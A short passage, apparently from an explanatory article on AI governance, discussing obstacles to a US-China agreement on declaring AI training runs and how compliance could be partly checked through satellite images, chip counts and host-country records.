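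An agreement between the United States and China is doubtful because each would suspect the other of leaving out its most sensitive models, especially military ones. The remote access rule has also made agreement harder, and China's foreign ministry says the rule contradicts what the two governments had agreed.

Governments could partly verify compliance with an agreement. Satellite images show large data centers, and the number of chips inside limits how much training is possible, so a government that reported nothing for two years while building very large clusters would look dishonest. A small undeclared run would be much easier to hide. For runs abroad, host governments such as Malaysia or Singapore could compare the developer's declaration with the operator's records.

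Before they could exchange such reports, both governments would have to start collecting them.
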